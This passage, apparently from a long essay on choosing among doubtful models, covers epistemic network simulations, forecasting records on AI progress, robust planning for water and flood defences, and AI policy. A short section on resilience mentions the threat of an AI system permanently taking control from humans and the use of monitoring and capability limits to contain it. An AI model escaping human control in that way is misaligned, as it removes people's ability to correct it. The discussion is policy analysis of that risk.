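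For those hard cases, Rosenstock and colleagues prefer other remedies. Some researchers can keep testing the option that looks worse, or the field can demand more data before it settles a question. Either way, everyone can still see all the results. Their preference supports pursuing a doubtful theory more than isolating the people who work on it. However, *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compares several ways to stop a community from settling too early, including stronger prior beliefs and fewer links between researchers, and finds that gains in accuracy often require a lot of resources.

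A shared source of advice can also make a community settle too early. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates 100 researchers who each make 20 yes-or-no choices about how to tackle a problem. For ten of these choices, an AI system recommends whatever the most successful researcher currently does. This reduced the variety of approaches by 25% on average. Moderate use of the AI still improved the final results when those ten choices had little effect on the value of the other ten. When the choices depended heavily on one another, the advice helped little or not at all, and heavy use did harm. Advice tailored to each researcher helped in many more conditions. Variety therefore helped only when it led the community to better approaches than it would otherwise have found.

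A researcher cannot use any of these simulations to work out how many people in her field should work on a doubtful theory. She would need to know how much the theories' prospects differ, how often evidence misleads, and how her colleagues change their minds. Rosenstock and colleagues say that nobody has a good sense of which real communities match which models. *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* goes further and argues that people should not treat the results of such simulations as informative about actual science. It suggests, though, that suitable robustness tests could make the simulations useful as evidence for historical and philosophical hypotheses.

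Kitcher's and Zollman's models also include a correct option from the start. A researcher who thinks every available theory is wrong may have a different reason to pursue one, namely that work on it could lead to a better theory. Kitcher acknowledges that a more realistic model would allow for this.

### Committing to a theory without believing it

A community may benefit when someone pursues an unlikely theory, but that doesn't settle what attitude that person should take towards it. Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* describes Ellie, an entomologist who studies the brightly coloured Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic. Ellie also thinks this is more likely, but she works on the theory that the moths use their colours to signal to one another, because few other people are working on it. She defends the signalling theory in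 print and sometimes asserts that it is true, though outside work she admits that she does not believe it.

Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude endorsement. A person who endorses a theory defends it within her field, reasons from it, plans research around it, and keeps working on it despite serious objections. She does this to help the whole field learn, which distinguishes endorsement from accepting a claim for practical convenience. She can endorse a theory she thinks is probably false, but not one she knows is false.

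Under that condition, a researcher who gives a ten-part account an 11% chance of being entirely right can endorse all of it. Once she knows that one part is false, she can no longer endorse the whole account as true. But Fleisher also allows people to endorse claims about a theory, such as the claim that it is an accurate enough model, which can be true even if part of the theory is known to be false.

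Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright defend a similar freedom for authors in *Scientific Conclusions Need Not Be Accurate, Justified, or Believed by Their Authors* (2021). They argue that the main conclusions of scientific papers do not have to meet the standards many philosophers set for assertion, which are that people should assert only what they know, or at least what they have good reason to believe. They use William Bragg's early twentieth-century work in physics as an example of successful science that violated these standards. They think science needs looser rules for published conclusions because it is a collective inquiry. The opposing view is that authors should believe what they publish, partly because people's beliefs are a useful guide to what is true.

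### Keeping confidence separate from effort

Losing that guide is most serious for people outside the field. In the molecule example, all 20 chemists agree that crystallography has twice the potential of model-building. But if the eight model-builders write as committed advocates, a funder will see a field divided 12 to 8 and may conclude that the experts disagree. A journalist who interviews only the model-builders could be even more mistaken.

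In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher answers the charge of insincerity by arguing that endorsement does not deceive. This is plausible among colleagues who know that researchers often act as advocates, but less plausible for funders and the public, who may take an assertion as a statement of belief. Fleisher also thinks laypeople and policy makers should usually defer to experts, and to do that they need to know what the experts believe. His theory, however, limits endorsement to a particular field of research, so Ellie should give her real opinion when she advises someone outside that field.

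A simulation by Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) illustrates why reports of confidence also matter within a field. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* gives simulated scientists two theories of combustion, one based on oxygen and the other on phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly release. The scientists can share what they expect under each theory, how strongly they favour each theory, or both. In one experiment, the evidence shifts towards oxygen, but only four of the 24 scientists see it clearly. The other 20 become almost certain of the oxygen theory before the simulation ends if the scientists share how strongly they favour each theory, but not if they share only what they expect under each.

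The simulated scientists report their confidence honestly, and each adjusts hers slightly towards the level her contacts report. An advocate who claimed 90% confidence while privately holding 20% would push the others in the wrong direction. Hallgren and colleagues did not test exaggeration. They also did not test whether pursuing an unpopular theory helps, since their scientists do not choose experiments and both theories remain available throughout.

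A researcher can avoid misleading people by reporting her credence and her plans separately. She might write that she gives a theory a 20% chance and will spend five years on it because few others are working on it. She has less reason to be this candid if funders reward confidence. A funder could ask every applicant for a credence, say that a low one will not count against the proposal, and judge the project by how neglected the theory is and what the work would reveal. The funder could also ask which results would make the applicant stop, since the persistence that sustains work on a good theory can also prolong work on a bad one.

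## Experiments and forecasting records

The designers of a simulation choose how its simulated researchers update their beliefs. To learn how real people handle doubtful models, economists have measured how much people will pay to avoid relying on such a model. Psychologists have compared the forecasts of people who trust one big idea with those of people who draw on many.

### What people pay to avoid a doubtful model

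Aydogan, Berger and colleagues ran what they believe was the first laboratory test of how people react to misspecification (*Three Layers of Uncertainty*, *Journal of the European Economic Association*, 2023). They offered 125 students at Bocconi University a €20 prize for a correct bet on the colour of a card drawn from a deck of red and black cards. Each student chose which colour to bet on, and the information they had about the deck varied.

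| Type of uncertainty | What the student knew |
|---|---|
| Simple risk | Half the cards in the deck are black |
| Compound risk | The deck comes from a pile in which half the decks are all black and half are all red |
| Ambiguity | Every deck in the pile is all black or all red, in unknown proportion |
| Misspecification | At least half the decks in the pile are all black or all red, and the others may contain any mixture |

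In another version, the decks had 25% or 75% black cards instead of none or all. For each bet, students chose 12 times between the bet and a sure sum of money, and the sum at which they switched showed what the bet was worth to them. A student with no reason to expect one colour more than the other should value every bet at €10 on average, unless she dislikes some kinds of uncertainty more than others.

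On average, students would give up 8.4% of the expected payoff, or 84 cents, to face compound risk instead of ambiguity, and 5.3% to face ambiguity instead of misspecification. When Aydogan and colleagues compared compound risk with misspecification directly, the figure was 10.5%, less than the sum of the other two, though the averages cover slightly different sets of answers.

Two follow-up experiments gave similar results. At a conference, 84 actuaries played for €200 and were willing to give up 13.1% to avoid ambiguity and misspecification together. Online, 740 students were willing to give up 11.2%, though each saw only one of the three kinds of deck that come from a pile. The Bocconi students had also disliked compound risk, which is equivalent to a 50% chance, but the actuaries and the online students on average did not. Trouble with arithmetic may therefore explain the dislike of compound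 risk, but it does not explain the dislike of doubtful models. Policymakers seem to share some of this dislike, since *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) cites a finding by two of the same economists that policymakers are generally averse to ambiguity.

The way people choose may not be the way they should choose. A student who tosses a coin to pick her colour has exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the deck contains, so paying to avoid the doubtful deck does not improve her chance. About a fifth of the Bocconi students treated all the decks alike, which is consistent with this reasoning. But the funder cannot use the same method, because choosing a grant at random would not give her a known chance of doing good.

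The measured aversion is also modest. A 10.5% discount would lower Tailored's expected value from 35 to about 31, still above Broad's 28. Aydogan and colleagues suspect that fear of misspecification matters more outside the laboratory, where nobody can check the true odds afterwards.

### Tetlock's study of expert judgement

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how accurate experts' forecasts are. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years and asked them for predictions both inside and outside their fields. His book *Expert Political Judgment* appeared in 2005. The experts made 82,361 predictions according to a PaperBackSwap listing, but about 28,000 according to other accounts. The larger figure may come from counting each possible answer to a question separately.

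Most questions had three possible answers. The journalist Lehrer, who interviewed Tetlock for *Wired*, reports that the experts picked the right one less than 33% of the time, so random guessing would have done slightly better. Tetlock describes the main finding as serious overconfidence (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Knowledge at Wharton).

The better forecasters differed from the rest in how they thought. Tetlock described the difference using two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things and combine them, even when they conflict. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes did better on both of Tetlock's measures, calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of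 the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

Foxes also learned more from surprises. In *Expert Political judgment*, Collins gives Tetlock's estimate that after a surprising result, foxes shifted their beliefs about 59% as far as Bayes's rule required, and hedgehogs only 19%. If the rule required confidence to drop from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would stop at about 62% and a typical hedgehog at 74%. In some exercises, hedgehogs shifted their beliefs in the wrong direction.

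Hedgehogs can still be useful to other people. Long Now (2007), summarising a talk by Tetlock, lists some of their many wrong predictions, including a global depression and a Dow Jones index of 36,000, but adds that the smartest foxes take pieces of ideas from many different hedgehogs. Foxes would have fewer ideas to draw on in a field without committed advocates.

Tetlock's results are evidence against believing one big idea, but weaker evidence against planning around one. The hedgehogs were overconfident in their forecasts. A funder who plans a grant around a detailed account, while giving the whole account an 11% chance of being right, does not make that mistake. The study also compared people who already thought in different ways, so it cannot show how much a hedgehog would improve by imitating a fox.

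### Why simple averages are hard to beat

A group can get some of the fox's advantage by averaging its members' forecasts. Giving more weight to the more accurate members often improves the result only slightly, and the right weights are hard to find.

Suppose two models forecast the same quantity, and their errors are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. The standard deviation of the errors is 10 points for model A and 12 for model B. If A gets weight w, the combined forecast has

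Average squared error = w² × 100 + (1 − w)² × 144

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Model A alone | 100 |
| Model B alone | 144 |
| Equal weights | 61 |
| Best possible weights (59% on A) | 59 |
| Weights estimated from ten past forecasts by each model | about 64 |

Averaging the models with equal weights removes well over a third of model A's squared error. Perfect weights would remove only two more percentage points, and an analyst has to estimate them from the models' records. With ten past forecasts from each model, luck distorts her estimates so much that she does worse than with equal weights. She needs about 28 from each to do as well. For an unprecedented event such as an AI catastrophe, she has no past cases from which to estimate the weights.

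Equal weights work badly when one model is much worse than the rest. If model B's standard deviation were 30, the simple average would have a squared error of 250, and she should use model A alone. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives an example from the forecasting site Metaculus. A team of the ten best AI forecasting bots scored 0.26 points per question below a team of ten professional forecasters, which is close to a tie. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals. So it is reasonable to drop forecasters with clearly bad records and weight the rest equally.

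### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) tested forecasters on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. Superforecasters are generalists who have been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The XPT ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

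According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups, and later joined mixed groups and forecast again. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. Even so, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. The experts were still more pessimistic, especially about AI.

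The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions that had known answers by 2025. It gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
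| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The results favour the experts on AI. They gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios gives a factor of about 65, but this greatly overstates the strength of the evidence because the outcomes were not independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

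Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had given a median forecast of $4.50 and experts $3.50. Applying a general rule that technology moves faster than people expect would have improved the AI forecasts but made the hydrogen forecasts worse.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and individuals in neither group beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation either. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and opinions about long-run risks, so a funder cannot use these scores to decide whose estimate of existential risk to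 trust.

### Training costs and a detailed model

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published a model that estimates when the computing power to train a transformative AI system will become affordable. Some of the tournament's questions covered inputs to this model, and Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's figures with the superforecasters' medians.

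| Input | Superforecasters | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the most expensive training run | $35 million by the end of 2024 | $1 billion by 2025 |
| Time for that spending to double afterwards | 8.4 years | 2.5 years |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 4.1 years | 2.5 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computing needed | 1.6 years | 2 to 3.5 years |

The superforecasters' figure for training costs was already too low more than a year before the deadline. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* cites a 2023 estimate of $60 million from the research group Epoch. The tournament's experts had given $60 million as their median for the end of 2024, which allowed for no growth after 2023. Cotra's $1 billion was far above Epoch's estimate, though it was for a later date. In 2022 she lowered her probability of a run that expensive by 2025.

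The forecasts differed partly because many tournament forecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiple, while Cotra asked how much companies would be willing to spend if they thought they could build a transformative system. Her model led her to consider a reason for rapid growth that is easy to miss when starting from current costs, though it also led her to overestimate. Real progress on the price of computing had passed both forecasts by 2023, but her updated figure was closer. Her question allowed for the discounts that large companies get, while the tournament asked about retail prices.

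With the superforecasters' medians as inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 for transformative AI. In 2020, Cotra's own median was 2050, and in 2022 it was 2040. Spending growth accounts for more of the gap than any other input the superforecasters forecast.

With the superforecasters' own inputs, the model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median answer in a survey was 3.75%. They may have had good reasons to doubt the model's other assumptions. But they also gave a 3% chance of the same level of economic growth by 2100. This is inconsistent, because that growth must be at least as likely by 2100 as by 2070. They evidently had not worked out their overall views on this subject very carefully.

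### How later AI forecasts have done

Forecasters can learn from a large error. In a 2021 contest run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, forecasters expected the best AI system to score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The score was far above their expected range. In the follow-up contest for 2023, the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, so he had slightly overestimated it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine learning researchers improved by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

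Most forecasts again underestimated AI progress in 2025 and 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July.

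The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a different group of experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

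Some forecasts did better. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by 2026. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, was too fast, but Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the real pace by July 2026 was about 75% of the scenario's.

Todd's comparison covers a short period and leans towards measures on which AI improved quickly. It provides little evidence about whether advanced AI would escape human control. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap (2024)* makes the more general point that tournament questions are far more precise than most real decisions. A funder can use these records to adjust when she expects AI capabilities to arrive, but not to judge how dangerous they would be.

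### When every forecaster makes the same mistake

Averaging protects against one bad model. If nine advisers estimate a quantity at 40 and a tenth mistakenly says 400, the mean is 76 and the median is still 40. But it can't remove an error that all the advisers share. Suppose each of n forecasts contains the same shared error, with standard deviation s, plus an independent error of its own, with standard deviation u. Then

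Average squared error of the mean = s² + u² / n

If s and u are both 10, a single forecast has an average squared error of 200. Averaging ten forecasts reduces the error to 110, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 101. Adding more advisers of the same kind cannot bring it below 100.

The tournament's forecasts of training costs had this problem. Any weighted average of the superforecasters' and experts' medians would have implied no growth in costs after 2023.

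Combining forecasts is more useful when they rest on different evidence, because they are less likely to err in the same direction. Todd set many of his early forecasts about halfway between a slower historical trend and a faster one that began in 2024. The faster trend continued, so his forecasts were too slow, but he would have done worse with the slower trend alone. A funder could combine expert opinion, trend extrapolation and a detailed model like Cotra's, provided she checks that the three do not all depend on the same assumption.

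The funder should also not treat agreement between her advisers as a measure of certainty. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts made up only about half of the total variation in their forecasts. The rest was each expert's own uncertainty, which the funder misses if she looks only at best guesses. She should ask each adviser for a range as well as a best guess. She should also ask for the evidence behind it, since ten advisers who took their dates from the same report give her little more information than one.

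## Robust planning in water, climate and AI policy

A water agency that has to decide about a reservoir this year can't wait to learn which climate forecast is right. Some agencies therefore spend less effort on finding the best forecast and more on finding the conditions under which their plan would fail.

The best-developed version of this approach is Robust Decision Making (RDM), which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out at the RAND Corporation in 2003. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. The idea grew out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of combat. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, British ships needed about two months to reach them, and sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war before the ships arrived. The modellers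 declined, saying their simulations were for insight. Bankes later distinguished models that can stand in for the real world from exploratory models, the kind RDM uses, which show what follows from each set of assumptions.

### The procedure

1. The people involved list their goals, their options, the uncertainties, and the models that connect options to results.
2. Analysts run each option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, called futures.
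3. They search the results for the few conditions that best separate the futures in which an option fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. They revise the option to cope with those conditions and test it again.
5. Everyone compares the trade-offs between the options that remain.

The second step matters because very different models can fit the same past. In an early application, Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they kept 1,611 combinations of values that reproduced economic history from 1950 to 2000. These combinations gave projections of emissions in the middle of this century that differed by up to a factor of ten.

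The funder can try the procedure on her three grants. Suppose she wants at least 20 units of good in every state. Broad does 40 units if the core is right but 10 if it is wrong, so it falls short in one state. She revises the plan by moving half the money to Contrary. If returns are linear, the mixture does 20 units in each of the two states where the core is right and 30 where it is wrong, so it meets her minimum in every state. Its expected value is 24, compared with 28 for Broad and 35 for Tailored. She still has to judge whether the protection is worth giving up four units relative to Broad or 11 relative to Tailored, because RDM doesn't settle that.

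### A water agency in Southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency serves a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 it got just over half its water from local groundwater, a third from imports and about 1% from recycling. It planned to use 75% more groundwater and recycle more than six times as much wastewater by 2025. The agency was confident that the plan would work if the climate stayed as it had been, but had not considered how it would do if the climate changed. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes what happened when analysts tested the plan.

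The analysts started from the combined projections of 21 global climate models, in which winter precipitation could rise by about 10% but was more likely to fall, by up to 20%. The plan did well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter, so they concentrated on 200 scenarios in which precipitation declined. These scenarios also varied other assumptions, such as the pace of the recycling programme and the price of imports. For each scenario, the analysts added the cost of supplying water over 35 years to the cost of any shortages. They counted the plan as failing if the total exceeded $3.75 billion, 20% more than the agency would expect to pay if all its assumptions held.

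The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 scenarios. High costs were likely when a sharp fall in precipitation coincided with a large climate-driven drop in imports and less rain soaking into the groundwater basin. The analysts then tested eight revised plans. Under four of them, the agency made improvements immediately and changed nothing afterwards. Under the other four, it made immediate improvements but also monitored its reserves, and invested in more efficient water use and stormwater capture if the five-year average fell below a set level.

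| Plan | Failures in 200 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Current plan, never changed | nearly 120 |
| Current plan, with new investments if reserves fall | about 30 |
| All the improvements made immediately | almost none |

Letting the agency respond to bad news removed 72% of the failures (Lempert and Groves 2010, *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change*). The reduction rose above 80% when the agency also expanded a groundwater bank and sped up recycling at the start.

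The analysts had left out the wetter scenarios, and they chose the others to cover the plausible combinations of assumptions, not to match how likely each combination was. The 120 failures therefore do not mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

Making every improvement immediately looks best in the table. The agency also expected many local sources to be cheaper than imports, so it had less reason to wait than an agency whose early options were expensive. But RAND notes that moving so fast could use up staff time and community goodwill. The agency used the results to explain its plan to its partners and to argue for some of the more aggressive measures.

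### The Colorado River study

The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used RDM on a much larger scale for the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. They tested current management against 23,508 futures running to 2060. Stratus Consulting's *Climate Change and Water Utility Planning* (2015) reports that the danger in the upper basin was a long-term average flow more than 8% below that of the past century, combined with an eight-year drought averaging less than about 11 million acre-feet a year. When both conditions held, the upper states failed to deliver enough water downstream 87% of the time.

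For Lake Mead, the large reservoir in the lower basin, the warning conditions were milder, with an average flow below 15 million acre-feet and an eight-year drought below 13 million. They covered 86% of the futures in which the lake fell too low. The 87%, by contrast, is the share of futures meeting the warning conditions that end in failure. Planners need both measures, because a warning that covered every future would catch all the failures but wouldn't help distinguish them from the successes.

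The study then tested four packages of measures, such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination, that would start only when reservoir levels or river flow fell below set thresholds. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5–7.5 billion a year. A package with more emphasis on the environment cost $4.75–5.25 billion a year but protected the lake less well. In follow-up work, Bloom (2015) found that if the chance of a severe decline in supply was around 30%, probably none of these measures would be enough, and the basin would need larger changes such as new pricing or water markets. Stress-testing a list of options can thus show that planners need to look beyond it, which they would not learn from ranking the options.

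### Adaptive plans and the Thames

An adaptive plan combines actions to take now with signposts (measurements that planners monitor) and triggers (the values at which they take a further action prepared in advance). London's flood defences have had such a plan since 2012. It assumes that the sea will rise 90 centimetres by 2100 but can cope with up to 2.7 metres, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016). The planners need the 90-centimetre figure only to set a first schedule, so they can use it without believing it.

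One trigger is based on the water level at Southend, near the mouth of the Thames estuary, that has a 0.1% chance of being exceeded in any year. When that level passes 5.24 metres above the standard reference height, the defences downstream of the Thames Barrier should be raised by 0.3 or 0.6 metres, according to the London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021). The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* says that officials check their indicators every five years and update the whole plan every ten.

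The first full update moved the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's long-term future from 2050 to 2040, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. Two options had originally looked best, but the review found that the costs and benefits of all the options were now much closer, so the agency kept every one open. The barrier becomes less reliable if it closes too often for proper maintenance. Higher upstream walls would let the agency allow higher tides up the river, so it could close the barrier less often, as the agency's *Managing future flood risk and the Thames Barrier* explains.

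In August 2026, Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 instead of in 2070, because it was closing more often than they had expected. The current plan allows 30 years from choosing an option in 2040 to having it in operation by 2070. If the work still takes 30 years, the agency would need to choose an option between 2020 and 2030. Monitoring can reveal a problem too late to deal with it, so planners have to set triggers early enough to allow for the work that follows. Preparing designs for several options before choosing one might save some of that time.

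### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory measures robustness by how wrong a best estimate can be before a plan fails. Yakov Ben-Haim, who also wrote the lecture notes on the optimizer's curse, developed it for people who have an estimate but no probabilities for their errors. A planner sets a minimum acceptable result and considers larger and larger errors until an option might miss it:

Robustness = the largest error h for which the option's worst result, anywhere within h of the estimate, still meets the minimum

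Suppose the funder wants an expected value of at least 20. She keeps her credence in the core at 60% but doubts p, her 10% credence in the whole account. Tailored's expected value is 6 + 290p, which falls below 20 when p is less than about 4.8%. Tailored therefore still meets her target if 10% is too high by up to about 5.2 percentage points. Broad meets it whatever p is, because its expected value stays at 28.

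The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that this search starts from an estimate that may be very poor and may never extend far from it. For example, a grant that falls short only when p is between 8% and 9% has a robustness of one percentage point, so it ranks below Tailored, which falls short over a much wider range. Defenders reply that the method sets no upper limit on the errors it considers. That helps an option that survives large errors, but if an option fails close to the estimate, its score doesn't reflect how it performs further away. Sniedovich also argues that info-gap is a form of maximin, the worst-case rule. RDM avoids the narrow search by testing futures across the whole range that planners consider plausible, though they can choose that range badly too.

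### Whether these methods improve decisions

The evidence is thin. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Testing the scenario hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017), participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. Some used a decision tool that presented the uncertainty as scenarios, and others used one that presented it as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that performed well across the full range of uncertainty. They seem to have done so mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

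This is decent evidence that how analysts present uncertainty affects what people choose. But the experiment did not test whether robust strategies lead to better results in real fisheries, or whether paying more attention to bad futures makes people too cautious. It also tested only one part of RDM, and Lempert helped invent the method.

Agencies that have used RDM mostly speak well of it. In interviews published by Stratus Consulting, California's Department of Water Resources said the method had shown that climate change threatened its plan more than population growth or land-use change did. Ordinary scenario planning had not identified the most important threats. But the department found that RDM took more money, time and technical skill. The Bureau of Reclamation considered its Colorado study a success, but thought the states would need more outreach before they accepted RDM as their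 main way of making decisions. These opinions come from people who chose to use RDM and had no similar agency without it for comparison.

The drop from 120 failures to 30 in the Inland Empire is also weaker evidence than it looks. The analysts tested the old and new plans in the same simulation. If the simulation left out a cause of shortages, such as a court ruling that limited pumping, running it thousands of times would not have revealed the omission. A better test would compare actual costs and shortages at similar agencies that did and did not use the method, but it would take decades.

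### The case for resilience in AI policy

RDM is harder to use for AI because it works best with a model that can trace an action to its results. Engineers can simulate how much water a new recycling plant would add in a dry decade, but nobody has a comparably well-tested model of how a licensing law would change the risk of losing control of AI. AI policymakers can still look for measures that don't depend on a single forecast, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) recommend in *AI as Normal Technology*.

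The two computer scientists expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions are slow to adopt new technology even when it improves quickly. They contrast this view with the worldview in which AI soon becomes superintelligent and may escape human control. They think probability estimates of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, so they do not average the two worldviews.

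A compromise between these worldviews may not work either. If governments allow only a few companies to build powerful AI, this could help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, it would concentrate power and make society dependent on a few suppliers. Encouraging open models, which anyone can download, would spread power and reduce that dependence, but could make a superintelligence harder to contain. Some people go further and argue that no AI plan is robust across these worldviews.

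Narayanan and Kapoor recommend improving society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever the cause. Their proposals include early warning systems, requirements to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI. They also want many defences placed outside the AI model. A model used to write a phishing email may lack the information needed to distinguish it from an ordinary business message, while an email provider can check who sent it and where its links lead. Such defences also work against criminals who use a model with no safeguards.

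### Objections to relying on resilience

Resilience helps little against a disaster from which nobody can recover. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, and its staff can learn from the experience. If an AI system permanently took control from humans, they would have no later chance to apply what they had learned. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this danger but think ordinary methods of control, such as monitoring and limits on what a system can do, are likely to keep it manageable. Someone who gives the superintelligence worldview even a 10% chance of being right could accept all their proposals and still want prevention.

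In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project raised a different objection, that people were already adopting AI quickly, often without waiting for their institutions to approve it. Since then, AI companies' revenue has grown unexpectedly fast, which counts against slow adoption, but the effects on employment and economic output have been small, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

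The speed of adoption matters because resilience takes time to build. An incident-reporting system needs staff, rules and some experience of real incidents. If dangerous systems arrive in two years and the reporting system takes four to build, the policy is not robust to short timelines. Choosing resilience over restrictions is therefore partly a bet on how fast AI will develop. Measures such as whistleblower protection are the easiest to defend because they are cheap, quick to introduce and useful in both worldviews, while open models are much harder to defend on these grounds.

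### Triggers for AI

Restrictions can also be adaptive. In 2024 Karnofsky described "if-then commitments", under which a company or government agrees in advance that if an AI model reaches a certain dangerous capability, specified protections must be in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that users could not easily get that help. People who disagree about when a model will reach that capability can still agree on what to do if one does, just as London's planners did not have to agree on the rate of sea-level rise.

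A tide gauge is a much better signpost than a test of an AI model, because the test may miss an ability that people later bring out with better instructions or tools. Clear signs may also come too late. If strong security takes 18 months to set up and a clear sign appears only six months before the danger, the developer must act on an earlier, less reliable sign.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of becoming dangerous, and an early sign appears in 90% of dangerous cases and 30% of harmless ones. When the sign appears, the chance of danger is

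0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%

Three in four alarms would be false. Acting on the sign would still be worthwhile on average if the precaution's downsides were less than a quarter as large as the harm it would prevent in a dangerous case. Those downsides should include lost benefits and any power the measure concentrates. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably rate them higher than Karnofsky would.

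The funder can apply the same thinking to Broad without a simulation. In an older RAND method, Assumption-Based Planning, planners first list the assumptions that would ruin a plan if they were wrong, then pick out those that could fail during the plan's lifetime. Broad might depend on newly trained researchers finding jobs where they can affect how companies build AI. The funder could make that more likely by arranging placements with AI developers, and track how many graduates get such jobs each year. If fewer than half do, say, she could move the remaining money from training to safety tests. She should choose that threshold before the first results arrive, when she has less reason to excuse a disappointing figure.

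## How one large funder has divided its money between worldviews

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been dividing its money between worldviews for about ten years and has published its reasons. It gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It supports health charities in poor countries, campaigns to get hens out of cages, scientific research and work on the risks of AI.

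### The case in 2016

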